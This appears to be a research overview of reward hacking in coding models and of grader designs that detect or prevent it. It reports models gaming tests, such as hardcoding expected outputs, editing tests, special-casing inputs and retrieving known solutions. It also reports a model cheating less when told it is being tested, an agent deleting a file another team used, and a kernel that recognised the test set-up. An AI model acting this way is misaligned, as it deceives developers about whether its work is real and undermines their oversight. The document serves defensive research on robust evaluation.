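On the one-off repair tasks, OpenAI's models mostly special-cased, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. If more than half of GPT-5's passes were special-casing, it hardcoded answers on at least 38% of these tasks. On the conflicting tasks, editing the tests made up over 79% of the Claude models' cheating, so Claude Opus 4.1 could have hardcoded answers on at most about a tenth of those tasks.

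The methods differ partly because the tests contain different kinds of contradiction. One extra line, `if n == 10: return 24`, can pass a one-off test. But a lookup table holds only one answer per input, so it can't pass two conflicting tests that expect 23 and 24 from the same input. To pass both, the program has to behave differently on the second call or return something that equals both numbers. Conflicting tests are therefore a less useful measure of ordinary hardcoding than one-off tests.

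Gabor and colleagues object that many of the hacks in *ImpossibleBench* consist of correcting a faulty test, which a developer might welcome even though the instructions forbade it. The objection is fair for test editing but not for special-casing. A program that returns 24 for f(10) is wrong according to the task description, whether the model wrote it that way deliberately or because it followed the test instead of the description.

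The two benchmarks produced different results on LiveCodeBench. Gabor and colleagues found hardcoding on 44% of ambiguous problems for GPT-5 and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4. Zhong and colleagues gave agents a similar set of tools and found cheating of any kind on about 0% of impossible problems for GPT-5 and 5% for Claude Sonnet 4. Gabor and colleagues suggest that a model is more willing to hardcode an answer that is valid but arbitrary than one that is false. The difference may be due as much to the instructions in *ImpossibleBench*, which covered what to do when a test was wrong.

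### Instructions, feedback and access to the tests

Zhong and colleagues tested the instructions separately on the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems. The models had no tools and couldn't edit the tests, so they could cheat only within the program itself. When the loosest prompt asked them to implement the function and pass all tests, GPT-5 and o3 each cheated more than 85% of the time. The strictest prompt, which told the model to stop and explain if a test was flawed, reduced the rate to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. The prompts didn't significantly affect the models' performance on the original problems.

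Both models still cheated more than 85% of the time when a second prompt left out the demand to pass all tests, so that demand was not the main cause. Models apparently try to pass even incorrect tests unless the prompt gives them something else to do. The wording mattered less on the repair tasks, where a looser prompt raised cheating from 54% to 66% for GPT-5 and from 50% to 55% for Claude Opus 4.1.

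Letting agents end the run by submitting a request for human help had a larger effect on those tasks. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Performance on the original tasks dropped slightly.

Prohibition alone is also unreliable against other kinds of cheating. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the AI evaluation organization METR, describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code or subverted the task's set-up. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces METR's comparison of prompts. The hacking rate was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with "Please do not cheat", and 95% when the prompt asked for methods that the task's designer likely intended. It was 70% when the prompt appealed to the work's importance for Alzheimer's research. All the percentages are multiples of five,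 so METR probably ran each prompt a few dozen times at most, and small differences may be noise.

Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, got a more favorable result in a larger test of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. Cheating included searching the web for published solutions and reading the file that held the answer. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more when told not to, and some of the cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test infrastructure.

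Feedback about failed tests increases cheating a little. When Zhong and colleagues allowed several submissions instead of one, the average cheating rate on the conflicting repair tasks rose from 33% to 38%, and the pass rate on the original tasks rose from 80% to 83%. Gabor and colleagues suspect a similar effect in Claude Code, which makes many quick edits and so is often reminded that its tests are failing.

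Access to the tests has the clearest effect on hardcoding. Hiding the tests cut the pass rate on impossible repair tasks almost to zero, and most of the remaining passes seemed to come from programs general enough to handle an unexpected test. Hiding the tests also lowered performance on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped the test editing that the Claude models relied on, but it didn't stop special-casing.

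### Hard tasks and easy ones

Models probably take shortcuts mainly when they can't solve the task. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) supports this for a shortcut other than hardcoding, retrieving a finished solution. Gui gave nine models 20 tasks from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM, with three runs per task. The agents could read files but not change them, and they couldn't see the tests, so they couldn't hardcode answers. Gui also removed later versions of the code and blocked the network, so the agents had no finished solution to retrieve.

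Nearly every model looked for one anyway. Agents usually first tried to solve the task honestly. When that stalled, they searched the project's history for the developers' fix, then Git's internal storage, and finally the rest of the disk. Gui measured difficulty by how much a task's reward varied between repeated runs, reasoning that tasks a model sometimes solves are at the edge of its ability. More models tended to look on tasks with more variation. The two tasks where no model looked were among those with the least variation. One was to correct an email address in a copyright notice, and the other was to add one missing entry to the description of an image format.

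The models also differed greatly in how often they searched for the answer. MiniMax M3.1 Flash did so on nine out of a subset of ten tasks. For Kimi K2.7, the study recorded only a query about installed packages on those ten, which Gui considers ordinary work for that task.

*ImpossibleBench* reports the opposite pattern, with models cheating more often on the impossible versions of repair tasks that were originally easier. Zhong and colleagues suggest that even a shortcut requires some understanding of the code, which takes longer to acquire on a hard task.

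The two results are compatible. Difficulty matters on ordinary tasks because a model that can solve the problem doesn't need to cheat. No model can pass an impossible task honestly, so what matters there is how easy it is to cheat. If the original repair is easy, the model soon has a program that passes every test except the altered one, and it only has to add a special case for that test. Hardcoding can therefore be a problem in training even on easy tasks, if their tests contain mistakes.

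### Figures for newer models

The newest figures mostly measure kinds of cheating other than hardcoding, and they vary widely between developers. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published a tracker that runs each model through 25 scenarios designed to reveal reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) also reports 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

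Gray Swan counts cases where a model tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or oversteps a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. A model could do badly on such scenarios but rarely hardcode answers, or do well on them and hardcode often.

Anthropic's own figures come closer to measuring hardcoding, though they don't isolate it. Its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report published with the model, gives results on a private set of coding tasks that are prone to reward hacking. According to Gabor and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote programs that failed held-out tests 5% of the time and triggered a cheating classifier 14% of the time. Both figures were 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. An honest bug can also make a program fail a held-out test, and Anthropic doesn't explain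 whether the classifier counts heuristics. Counting them could change the results a lot, since a GPT-5 judge flagged 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's *EvilGenie* runs as reward hacking, and 25.3% when heuristics were included. Gabor and colleagues found no reward hacking by Claude Sonnet 4.5 on *EvilGenie*.

A low rate on one benchmark may not carry over to another. Gui found no attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 to retrieve answers, apart from one routine package query, and concluded that recent Claude models had overcome an earlier problem. But Rogero describes an audit by Cursor, the code-editor company, of 731 runs by the same model on SWE-bench Pro. A language model classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Gui's tasks were private and had no answer available to retrieve, and Gui counted some routine browsing of a project's history as honest.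 Either difference could explain part of the gap, but together the two results make it hard to conclude that the behavior has disappeared.

Other reports give no usable rates. According to *What Liquid AI's test-cheating model means for you* (Owen, 2026), Liquid AI said in October 2026 that one of its models had gamed coding tests and then recognized that it was in a sandbox. The blog post *reward hacking* compares about 80 open-weight models on hard Python puzzles and finds that reasoning models cheat far more than those that answer without reasoning first.

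In an overview for the research institute MIRI, Rogero finds no consistent relation between capability and cheating. Cursor found that more capable models generally cheated more, except for GPT models. Zhong and colleagues found the same, except for Claude models. On a third benchmark, SpecBench, more capable models cheated less. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated on them.

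### Better models or easier tasks?

Gabor and colleagues revised *EvilGenie* in May 2026 and added newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro. They found no significant trend in reward hacking over time across all models. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, however, reward hacking declined with each release after Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had an unusually high rate on clear problems.

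The decline could be due to newer models solving more of the problems, since a model doesn't need to hardcode an answer when it can solve the problem. Suppose a model hardcodes answers to 5% of the problems it can't solve and none of the others. If it can solve 40% of a benchmark, it hardcodes answers to 3% of all problems. A successor that can solve 90% does so for only 0.5%, even though its rate on the problems it can't solve is still 5%. Gabor and colleagues raise this possibility and say that the hacking may have moved to harder tasks.

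The comparison between the commercial agents depends heavily on the denominator. Claude Code hardcoded answers on 2.1% of all clear problems, and Codex on 0.7%. But Claude Code had 84 problems without an honest, correct solution, while Codex had 33. As a share of those, the rates are 3.6% and 3.0%. Four hardcoded programs are too few to prove that the agents are alike, but the threefold difference may reflect programming skill more than honesty.

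Impossible tasks avoid this problem because no model can solve them honestly. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated on them less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, which is better evidence of a real change in behavior. Zhong and colleagues saw less improvement among OpenAI's models.

A newer difficulty is that some models behave differently when told they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Claude models in an environment with a planted shortcut, with and without a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. With the line, the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%.

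Even without the line, the newer model cheated less in this environment. Its average cheating rate across a set of such environments was also lower, at about 10% compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, peralice found that Fable 5.2 exploited the flaw, and judged that it exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. peralice describes these results as very tentative. If they hold up, tests with planted shortcuts will underestimate how often the newest models game a real training task, and the two Claude models' identical 4.1% in Gray Swan's scenarios may hide a difference between them or make both look more honest than they are.

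To compare generations of models fairly, researchers would have to replace tasks as models learn to solve them, and count hardcoded programs separately for the tasks each model fails to solve. Developers can do this separate count on their own training tasks, with the same tests, prompts and feedback used in training.

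## Which tests can a hardcoded answer not pass?

A model can hardcode an answer only for inputs it knows or can guess while it writes the program. If the grader runs the finished program on other inputs, a lookup table has no answers for them, so hardcoding earns no reward and training doesn't reinforce it. In the running example, the if chain covers only 10, 100 and 1000, so it fails on f(37).

Developers can apply this principle in several ways, which differ mainly in where the inputs come from and how the grader determines the correct outputs. All of them need a sealed grader, because a program that can read the expected outputs while it runs can pass any test.

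### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a program gives the right output on a fraction q of all possible inputs, and the grader draws k inputs independently at random. The program passes each test with probability q and all k with probability qᵏ.

| Program | Share of inputs it gets right | Passes 10 tests | Passes 100 tests | Tests needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If chain with three entries, n from 1 to 1000 | 0.3% | almost never | almost never | 1 |
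| Always "no", when half the answers are "no" | 50% | 0.1% | almost never | 7 |
| Always "no", when 95% of answers are "no" | 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 90 |
| Real attempt that fails on 1 input in 100 | 99% | 90% | 37% | 459 |

A single test on a random input nearly always catches a program that returns hardcoded answers through a chain of if statements. A program that always prints the same answer is harder to catch when that answer is correct for most inputs, and a program that fails only on rare inputs is even harder to catch.

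These figures apply when the grader draws new inputs for every program. If developers instead draw ten tests once per problem and reuse them, and 95% of answers are "no", about 60% of the problems will have only "no" tests. A program that always prints "no" passes those problems every time. Drawing new inputs makes this persistent error random, and random errors did less damage when Egashira and colleagues added both kinds to a grader.

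Choosing inputs deliberately works better than drawing more of them at random. If five tests have the answer "yes" and five have the answer "no", a program that always prints the same answer will fail. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write tests this way. The prompt includes a warning that when nearly all random inputs have the answer "No", a program that always prints "No" would pass every test. In one of the paper's examples, a program must decide whether repeated multiplication by 2 or 3 can turn one number into another. The answer is no for most random pairs, so the test writer takes a number and multiplies it by 2 or 3 several times to get a pair for which the answer is yes.

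Choosing test inputs deliberately also catches rare errors. In another example in the prompt, the task is to decide whether a whole number from 1 to 100 is the sum of two positive even numbers. A program that outputs yes for every even number is wrong only for 2, so it would pass 39 random tests about two times in three, but it would always fail a test with the input 2.

### Hidden tests

Hidden tests are the easiest option when a task already has tests, because developers only have to withhold some of them from the model. On the clear problems in *EvilGenie*, no hardcoded program passed all the visible and hidden tests.

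However, existing tests may be too weak. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) introduced CodeContests, a dataset of contest problems with about 12 tests each. The paper examined by hand one accepted program for each of 50 problems that its model had apparently solved. Although these programs had passed the original tests, 62% of them were wrong.

"Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode" creates more tests by making small changes to existing inputs, such as increasing a number or swapping two characters. It runs 30 correct solutions on each new input and keeps the input only if all 30 give the same output. For the problems used in evaluation, it also requires at least five hidden or generated tests with at least two different outputs between them, so that a program printing a constant cannot pass. With about 200 tests per problem, the share of wrong programs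 among those accepted fell to 4%. The share was still 46% when programs that were correct but too slow were also counted.

Many test suites used for training still have such gaps. Zhang cites an audit of two public collections of reinforcement learning coding tasks, in which 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution.

On larger projects, hidden tests should also check behavior that the visible tests don't. *SpecBench* (2026) gives coding agents long tasks such as building a SQL database. Visible tests check each feature separately, such as selecting rows, joining tables and grouping results, while hidden tests combine the features in one query. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests on every task, but the gap between visible and hidden results grew with the complexity of the task. *SpecBench* calls this gap reward hacking, although the gap also includes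 failures by programs that don't cheat but whose parts don't work together. A reward based on the hidden tests would discourage both.

Hidden tests do not eliminate overfitting. In *The Verification Horizon*, an automated review of a Qwen model's software repairs flagged overfitting to visible tests in 30% of rollouts. The flagged rollouts passed the final test suite, and so earned the reward, 51.6% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all rollouts. The lower pass rate may just mean that the model overfits more on hard tasks.

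Fixed hidden tests also weaken when a training run repeats the same tasks many times, because the reward reinforces any guess that happens to pass.

### Fresh inputs and reference solutions

Generating inputs after the model has submitted its program avoids this problem, but it requires software that produces valid inputs and a trusted reference solution that computes the right outputs. For programming-contest problems, *HARDTESTGEN* creates the inputs and uses existing human-written solutions to compute the outputs. He et al. generated their tests before training and kept them fixed, but most of the inputs come from small generator programs, which a grader could rerun for each submission.

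For each problem, a language model (GPT-4o) produces up to three sets of inputs:

- ten small inputs that the model writes directly, imitating the examples in the problem
- larger inputs from a generator program, either 20 random ones or, if the answers fall into categories such as yes and no, ten for each category
- "hacking" inputs, for which the model first describes several flawed solutions and then writes generators for inputs on which they would fail or run too slowly

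The model also writes a program that rejects invalid inputs. The system then runs up to eight human-written solutions on the remaining inputs. If two solutions agree on more than 90% of the inputs, the system keeps the inputs on which they agree as tests. About a quarter of the problems have several acceptable outputs, so the model writes a special comparison function for each of them.

This produced tests for 26,600 of 32,500 problems. For 6.6% of the problems, every supposedly correct solution was wrong. Generating the tests cost $0.23 per problem on average. Problems have an average of 39 tests each, and checking one program takes about five seconds on a CPU, partly because the grader stops at the first failure.

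He and colleagues compared their tests with CodeContests and with another dataset, TACO. They used official contest verdicts to determine which programs were correct. Precision is the share of accepted programs that are correct, and recall is the share of correct programs that the tests accept. The figures are averages over four levels of difficulty:

| Tests | Precision, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Recall | Precision, GPT-4o | Recall |
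|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 51.6% | 86.0% | 84.7% | 89.0% |
| TACO | 61.0% | 79.0% | 87.8% | 75.4% |
| HARDTESTGEN, small inputs only | 42.4% | 92.3% | 80.9% | 97.7% |
| … plus random or per-category inputs | 64.7% | 92.0% | 91.2% | 96.9% |
| … plus hacking inputs | 79.2% | 91.7% | 93.2% | 96.5% |

The same tests are much less reliable for the weaker model because more of its programs are wrong. On the hardest problems, 44% of the Qwen programs that passed the full set of tests were still wrong. CodeContests does far worse here than you would expect from its 4% error rate, mainly because He and colleagues count slow programs as wrong.

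The variety of tests matters more than their number. Randomly removing 60% of the official contest tests for a sample of problems lowered precision by only 0.6 points, so most of those tests were redundant. Removing the same share of the HARDTESTGEN tests lowered precision by 5.9 points.

Better tests also seemed to help training. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on about 5,000 problems, once with TACO's tests and once with their own, stronger tests, and evaluated both models on 105 new problems. With ten attempts per problem, the original model solved 59, the model trained on TACO's tests solved 60, and the model trained on the stronger tests solved 68. With a single attempt, the rates were 38.5%, 37.0% and 39.4%. The differences are small and come from one run of each kind. The study provides direct evidence about wrong and slow programs in general, but it didn't count hardcoded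 ones.

### One program for a family of questions

A related design varies the question itself and requires one program to answer every version. *CC-LEARN* (Ye, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) applies this design to general-knowledge questions. One example asks whether *Control Room* and *Meeting Resistance* are both documentary films that involve Iraq. Placeholders replace the specifics, so the model sees only "Are Film1 and Film2 both DocumentaryType films that involve Country?" The model then writes a Python function that takes the specifics as inputs and looks up simple facts by calling a second language model.

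The system runs the function on the original question and five variants with other films and countries. Since the model writes the function without seeing any of the values, it can't hardcode an answer for a particular film. The function could still return the same answer every time, and whether that passes depends on the mix of answers. In one example from the prompt that generates the variants, the answer to all six questions is "yes".

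Each correct answer to the six questions earns 0.2, for a maximum of 1.2. A function loses 0.6 if it makes no lookups and gains 0.6 if it makes at least two. The second model refuses questions that need several steps of reasoning, and each refusal lowers the reward by 0.1. If all six answers are "yes", a function that only runs `return 1` (the code for "yes") earns 0.6. But a function that makes two simple lookups, ignores the results and returns 1 earns 1.8, the highest possible reward. Balancing the "yes" and "no" answers would be a more reliable safeguard than rewarding lookups.

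Training on variants helped a little. Ye and colleagues counted a program as successful if it answered at least four of the six questions correctly. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the success rate was 19.0% before training, 25.4% after training on the original questions alone and 29.8% after training on both the originals and the variants. Each margin of error is about four points, so the gap between the last two rates could be chance. On the other four datasets, that gap was under two points.

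Some generated questions also have wrong labels. Human reviewers found that 92% of a sample were labeled correctly. At that rate, if errors are independent, all five variants have correct labels only 66% of the time, so a perfect program would often fail a rule that required six out of six. But six independent coin flips would pass the four-out-of-six rule 34% of the time.

### Tasks without a reference solution

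Most programming tasks don't come with many correct solutions the way contest problems do. Even among the contest problems that He and colleagues collected, about a third came with none.

A slow solution can sometimes serve as the reference. He et al. had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a brute-force program for each problem. Such a program tries every possibility, which makes it easier to get right than an efficient one. The brute-force program computes the expected outputs for ten small but tricky inputs. An eleventh test uses the largest allowed input and only checks that the submitted program finishes in time, because the brute-force program is too slow to compute the expected output. On 165 contest problems, these tests accepted 17.7% of wrong programs and rejected 2.2% of correct ones. An earlier method, in which a language model writes the inputs and outputs directly, accepted 32.5% of wrong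 programs and rejected 2.6% of correct ones.

Developers can also check a property of the output instead of its exact value. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) defines a property as a condition that must hold for every valid input. A property-based test generates many inputs and checks the condition on each. Writing such a test requires a property worth checking, a generator that produces only valid inputs, and an oracle that can decide whether the property holds.

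In the running example, raising n by one should increase f by n if n is a multiple of 3 or 5, and otherwise leave f unchanged. A grader can pick a random n, run the program on n and n + 1, and check the difference without knowing either sum. The if chain fails this test immediately. A program that always returns 0 passes when n is a multiple of neither, which is 8 times out of 15, so the grader should deliberately include some multiples. It should also check that f(1) is 0, because a program whose answers are all 100 too high would otherwise pass.

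A constant answer can pass tests of weaker properties. For example, if the tests check only that f(n) is a whole number, is never negative and never decreases as n grows, a program that returns 0 for every n passes. The survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) reports that properties written by language models are often trivial, such as checking only the type of the result, or false for the program they are supposed to test.

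*Option-GRPO* (2026) describes a training reward that needs no stored test cases. Code that runs and returns a value of the expected type earns 0.7, and code that also passes automatically generated property tests earns 1.0. A program that returns a constant of the right type would earn most of the reward without doing the task. The last phase of training adds a bonus for programs whose outputs match those of other programs in the same group, and a group of programs that all return the same constant would earn that bonus in full.

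*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that failing an incomplete check is reliable evidence that a program is wrong, but passing every such check doesn't prove that it is right. A failure is less reliable evidence when the checker is a language model looking for errors, because it may reject valid solutions. Property tests are incomplete checks, so on this view they are better suited to removing hardcoded programs than to showing that the rest are correct.

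### Renaming the objects in a task

A grader can also change a task in a way that shouldn't affect the solution. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used this method to measure a form of hardcoding in logic puzzles and then to prevent it in training.

In each puzzle, the model reads a description of some trains, their cars, and whether each train goes east or west. It has to find a short logical rule that explains the directions. In the simplest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west, so a valid rule is that a train goes east if it has a red car. The model writes its rule as a small logic program, which the grader runs on the trains in the puzzle.

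If the grader checks only those trains, the model can also answer "train0 goes east". This labels both trains correctly but contains no rule, like an if chain that returns the expected outputs. To catch it, Helff and colleagues rename the objects, so that train0 becomes t1 and its car becomes c1, and leave colors and other attributes unchanged. The red-car rule still works, but an answer that mentions train0 doesn't. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the original puzzle and fails the renamed one.

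#### Shortcuts by model, difficulty and effort

The researchers gave each model 1,000 puzzles, 250 at each of four levels of difficulty:

| Model | Shortcuts, basic and easy | Shortcuts, medium | Shortcuts, hard | Hard puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
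| GPT-5 nano | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | 3 | 3 | 7 | 2% |
| Olmo-3 32B and 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0–2% |
| Eight models without RLVR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0–14% |

More than 90% of the shortcuts were on medium and hard puzzles, which fits the idea that models take shortcuts when they can't solve a task. But failure alone doesn't explain the differences between models. GPT-5 took a shortcut on about 1% of the hard puzzles it couldn't solve, GPT-5 mini at high effort on 42%, and GPT-5 nano on 76%. At low effort, GPT-5 mini failed 92% of the hard puzzles and never took a shortcut. With more reasoning, it solved more puzzles and took more shortcuts.

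Some answers listed the eastbound trains openly. Others were phrased as a rule but only listed individual cars, as in "a train goes east if it has car0_1, or …". Helff and colleagues find this second form particularly worrying because it looks like a valid answer. But they had no access to the models' reasoning, and the prompt asked for a rule, so the form doesn't prove that the models intended to hide anything.

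Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to RLVR, since the eight models without it took none. The table alone is weak support for this. OpenAI has not published how it trained its models in the table, so Helff and colleagues had to presume which ones used RLVR, and two of the Olmo models took no shortcuts despite having it. Comparing Olmo-3 32B with Olmo-3.1 32B is more informative, because Olmo-3.1 received the same training for longer and took 13 shortcuts, while Olmo-3 took none.

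#### Two training runs with different graders

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3 model on the puzzles for about 500 steps. One copy was rewarded on the original puzzles and the other on the renamed ones. Everything else was the same, and the researchers tracked both scores in both runs.

In the first run, the two scores rose together until about step 250, when the score on the renamed puzzles levelled off while the score on the original puzzles kept climbing. By the end they were about 3.5 points apart, on a scale with a maximum of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

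This experiment comes close to the one missing from Zhang's comparison of weak and strong tests, because here the model could see the expected answers and learned to copy them. The grader that rejected copied answers kept the model from learning to do this. However, the experiment had only one run with each grader, on one kind of puzzle, with a fairly small model.

#### What renaming can miss

The grader can rename the items in a test's input and keep the same expected answer. For example, a program that finds the shortest route between two towns should return the same distance after the grader renames every town, but a lookup table that uses the original names as keys fails.

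But `return 42` still passes after the renaming, because renaming doesn't change the right distance. In the train puzzles, a program could also pass the renamed test by listing each eastbound train's colors and other attributes instead of its name. Catching these hardcoded answers would require new maps for the constant and new trains for the list.

### Attacking the grader before training

Developers can check for such gaps before training by submitting wrong programs to the grader. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) calls this fuzzing the verifier, after the practice of feeding software many awkward inputs to find its faults.

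Ray generated wrong solutions to simple exercises such as adding numbers, reversing a string and counting vowels. Some hardcoded the answers to the visible tests, some printed the expected text without returning it, and others failed on unusual inputs, used the wrong function name or never finished. A deliberately flawed grader accepted 55 of 100. After Ray changed it to check only returned values, it accepted 26. Adding hidden tests brought the number to zero. Further checks of function names and running time made no difference because no wrong programs were left to catch.

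A second test used 20 programs written for four tasks in the style of the HumanEval benchmark. Both graders accepted the four correct programs. The flawed grader also accepted all 16 wrong ones, which the stricter grader rejected.

This study is very small and artificial. Ray planted the faults in the grader, wrote the kinds of program that would exploit them and then added the matching fixes, so a final count of zero is unsurprising. The set of 100 contained no correct programs, so only four programs outside it test whether the stricter grader rejects correct ones. Ray also didn't train a language model on any of these graders. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often real graders have these faults.

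The procedure is still useful, because it takes little computing power and a script can write some of the attacks. For every training task, the script can build a lookup table from the visible tests and a constant program for each common answer, then submit them to the grader. If any of them earns full reward, that task's tests need work. This complements Zhang's audit, which can miss a rare shortcut.

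### Tests that reject correct programs

The main objection to stricter tests is that they may reject good programs, as some widely used tests already do. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6% of the benchmark's problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had flawed tests that rejected working solutions.

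Many such rejections come from comparing outputs too literally or from testing requirements not stated in the task. In one example from He and colleagues, the task was to divide two numbers, with a small error allowed. A correct program failed TACO's tests because they compared the printed digits as text. Adding a numerical tolerance fixes this without helping a hardcoded program. In the comparison of test sets above, the HARDTESTGEN tests had higher precision and recall than the two older sets. Adding the harder inputs to the small ones raised precision by 37 points for the Qwen model and lowered recall by less than one point. Requiring programs to handle harder inputs is thus largely separate from being strict about output format.

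Tests with very large inputs can reject a correct program if the grader's computer is slower than the one the time limit was set for. He et al. saw this in one case and suggest using slightly smaller inputs.

Rejecting correct programs also tends to damage training less than accepting wrong ones. In an extreme case, Egashira and colleagues used a grader that rejected every answer written in English, and training was delayed but didn't collapse. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and an OLMo model learned to insert repetitive words that got its answers past the language detector. If the grader rejects everything in some area, the model learns nothing there.

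A faulty test can reward hardcoding if the model can see it. If a visible test expects f(20) to be 79 instead of 78, a program with a special case for 20 passes and gets all the reward. If the same test is hidden, correct programs fail, all rollouts score 0, and GRPO gets no learning signal from the task. Hiding the tests therefore limits the harm from mistakes in them.

Model developers can remove many faulty tasks before training. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team first checks that each repair task's tests fail on the original code and pass on the project developers' fix. This doesn't guarantee that the tests match the instructions. Some tests checked a feature the task never mentioned, and others expected output with a spelling mistake.

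The team therefore built an agent that explores each task's code and tests, then judges whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. In judging whether the tests match, its best version reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 81% against human labels. Tasks that a Qwen model never solved were much more likely to be faulty than tasks it often solved. Removing faulty tasks before reinforcement learning improved results on two software-repair benchmarks, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, and left results on SWE-bench Verified about the same.

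## Can hardcoding be found by inspecting the code or how it was written?

Fresh inputs catch a lookup table only if somebody can generate them and knows the right answers, and for many tasks nobody has written software to do that. Developers can still examine the program's code and the record of how the model wrote it, neither of which an output-only grader checks. For example, a loop and a chain of if statements can produce identical outputs on every test, but the difference is visible in the code.

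### Static checks

A static check examines a program without running it. Python includes a module called `ast` that breaks source code into a tree of constants, comparisons, function calls and other parts. A short script can search this tree for three signs of hardcoding:

- constants that match an expected output
- branches or table entries for the exact inputs in the tests
- an input that the program never uses

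For the running example and its three visible tests, the checks give these results:

| Program | Contains expected outputs | Singles out test inputs | Never uses its input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop that adds the multiples | no | no | no |
| `return 233168` | yes | no | yes |
| Chain of if statements | yes | yes | no |
| `{10:23,100:2318,1000:233168}[n]` | yes | yes | no |

But the checks miss simple variations. `return 233167 + 1` doesn't contain the expected output, 233168, and `return 233168 + 0*n` includes the input `n`, but its result doesn't depend on it. A better script could simplify the arithmetic and trace whether the input can affect the result, but no script can do this for every program. *The Verification Horizon* cites Rice's theorem as the reason, which states that no algorithm can decide any nontrivial property of what programs compute.

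Developers already use static checks when they train or run models that write GPU kernels, small programs that do heavy calculations on graphics processors. The usual shortcut is to call an existing implementation instead of writing a new one. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes programs that define a kernel without calling it, discard its result, or combine the data with values that change nothing, much like `0*n`. To catch them, it uses an LLM judge and reachability analysis, which traces which parts of a program can run. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) uses Python's `ast` module to reject invalid candidates before compiling them.

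*Kevin* (2025) uses a blunter rule, giving zero reward to any kernel that contains the Python keywords `try`, `except` or `pass`, because its model had used them to fall back on the existing implementation. Kernels rarely need these keywords, so the ban probably rejects few good ones, but it would reject many good programs in ordinary Python.

### A correct program that looks hardcoded

Suppose the task is to return the number of days in a given month of a non-leap year, and the tests are days(1) = 31, days(2) = 28 and days(4) = 30. A sensible programmer would write this:

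```python
def days(month):
    return {1:31, 2:28, 3:31, 4:30, 5:31, 6:30,
            7:31, 8:31, 9:30, 10:31, 11:30, 12:31}[month]
```

The program contains every expected output and has an entry for every tested input, so it triggers the same two checks as the lookup table for f. But it is correct, and a table is the natural way to write it.

Developers can tell the two apart by changing the input slightly and running the program again. In the month-length program, changing 2 to 3 gives 31 days, the correct answer. In the running example, changing 10 to 11 should give 33, but the if chain returns nothing. The new input has to be valid (there is no month 13), and somebody has to know the correct answer for it.

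*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives rules for auditing programs that have already passed a coding benchmark. An LLM agent extracts the constants from the submitted code, compares them with those in the tests and judges each match individually. Under the rules, matches on 0, empty strings and standard error messages are usually harmless, but matches on exact expected outputs or values specific to one test are not. If the code has branches for exactly the tested inputs and its general case is wrong, the agent changes those inputs slightly.

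A suspicion counts against a program only if the agent can write a test that the program fails and a reference solution passes. A second agent then checks that the task description requires the tested behavior.

A tester also has to change the right part of the input. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) describes a task to speed up ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The test inputs were all positive, so ReLU left them unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that compared properties of the input, such as its shape, with the known test set-up and returned the input untouched if they matched. The program ran 374 times faster than the standard version. For other shapes it called a real ReLU kernel, so changing the shape would not have exposed it. A tester would have to keep the shape and make some of the numbers negative.

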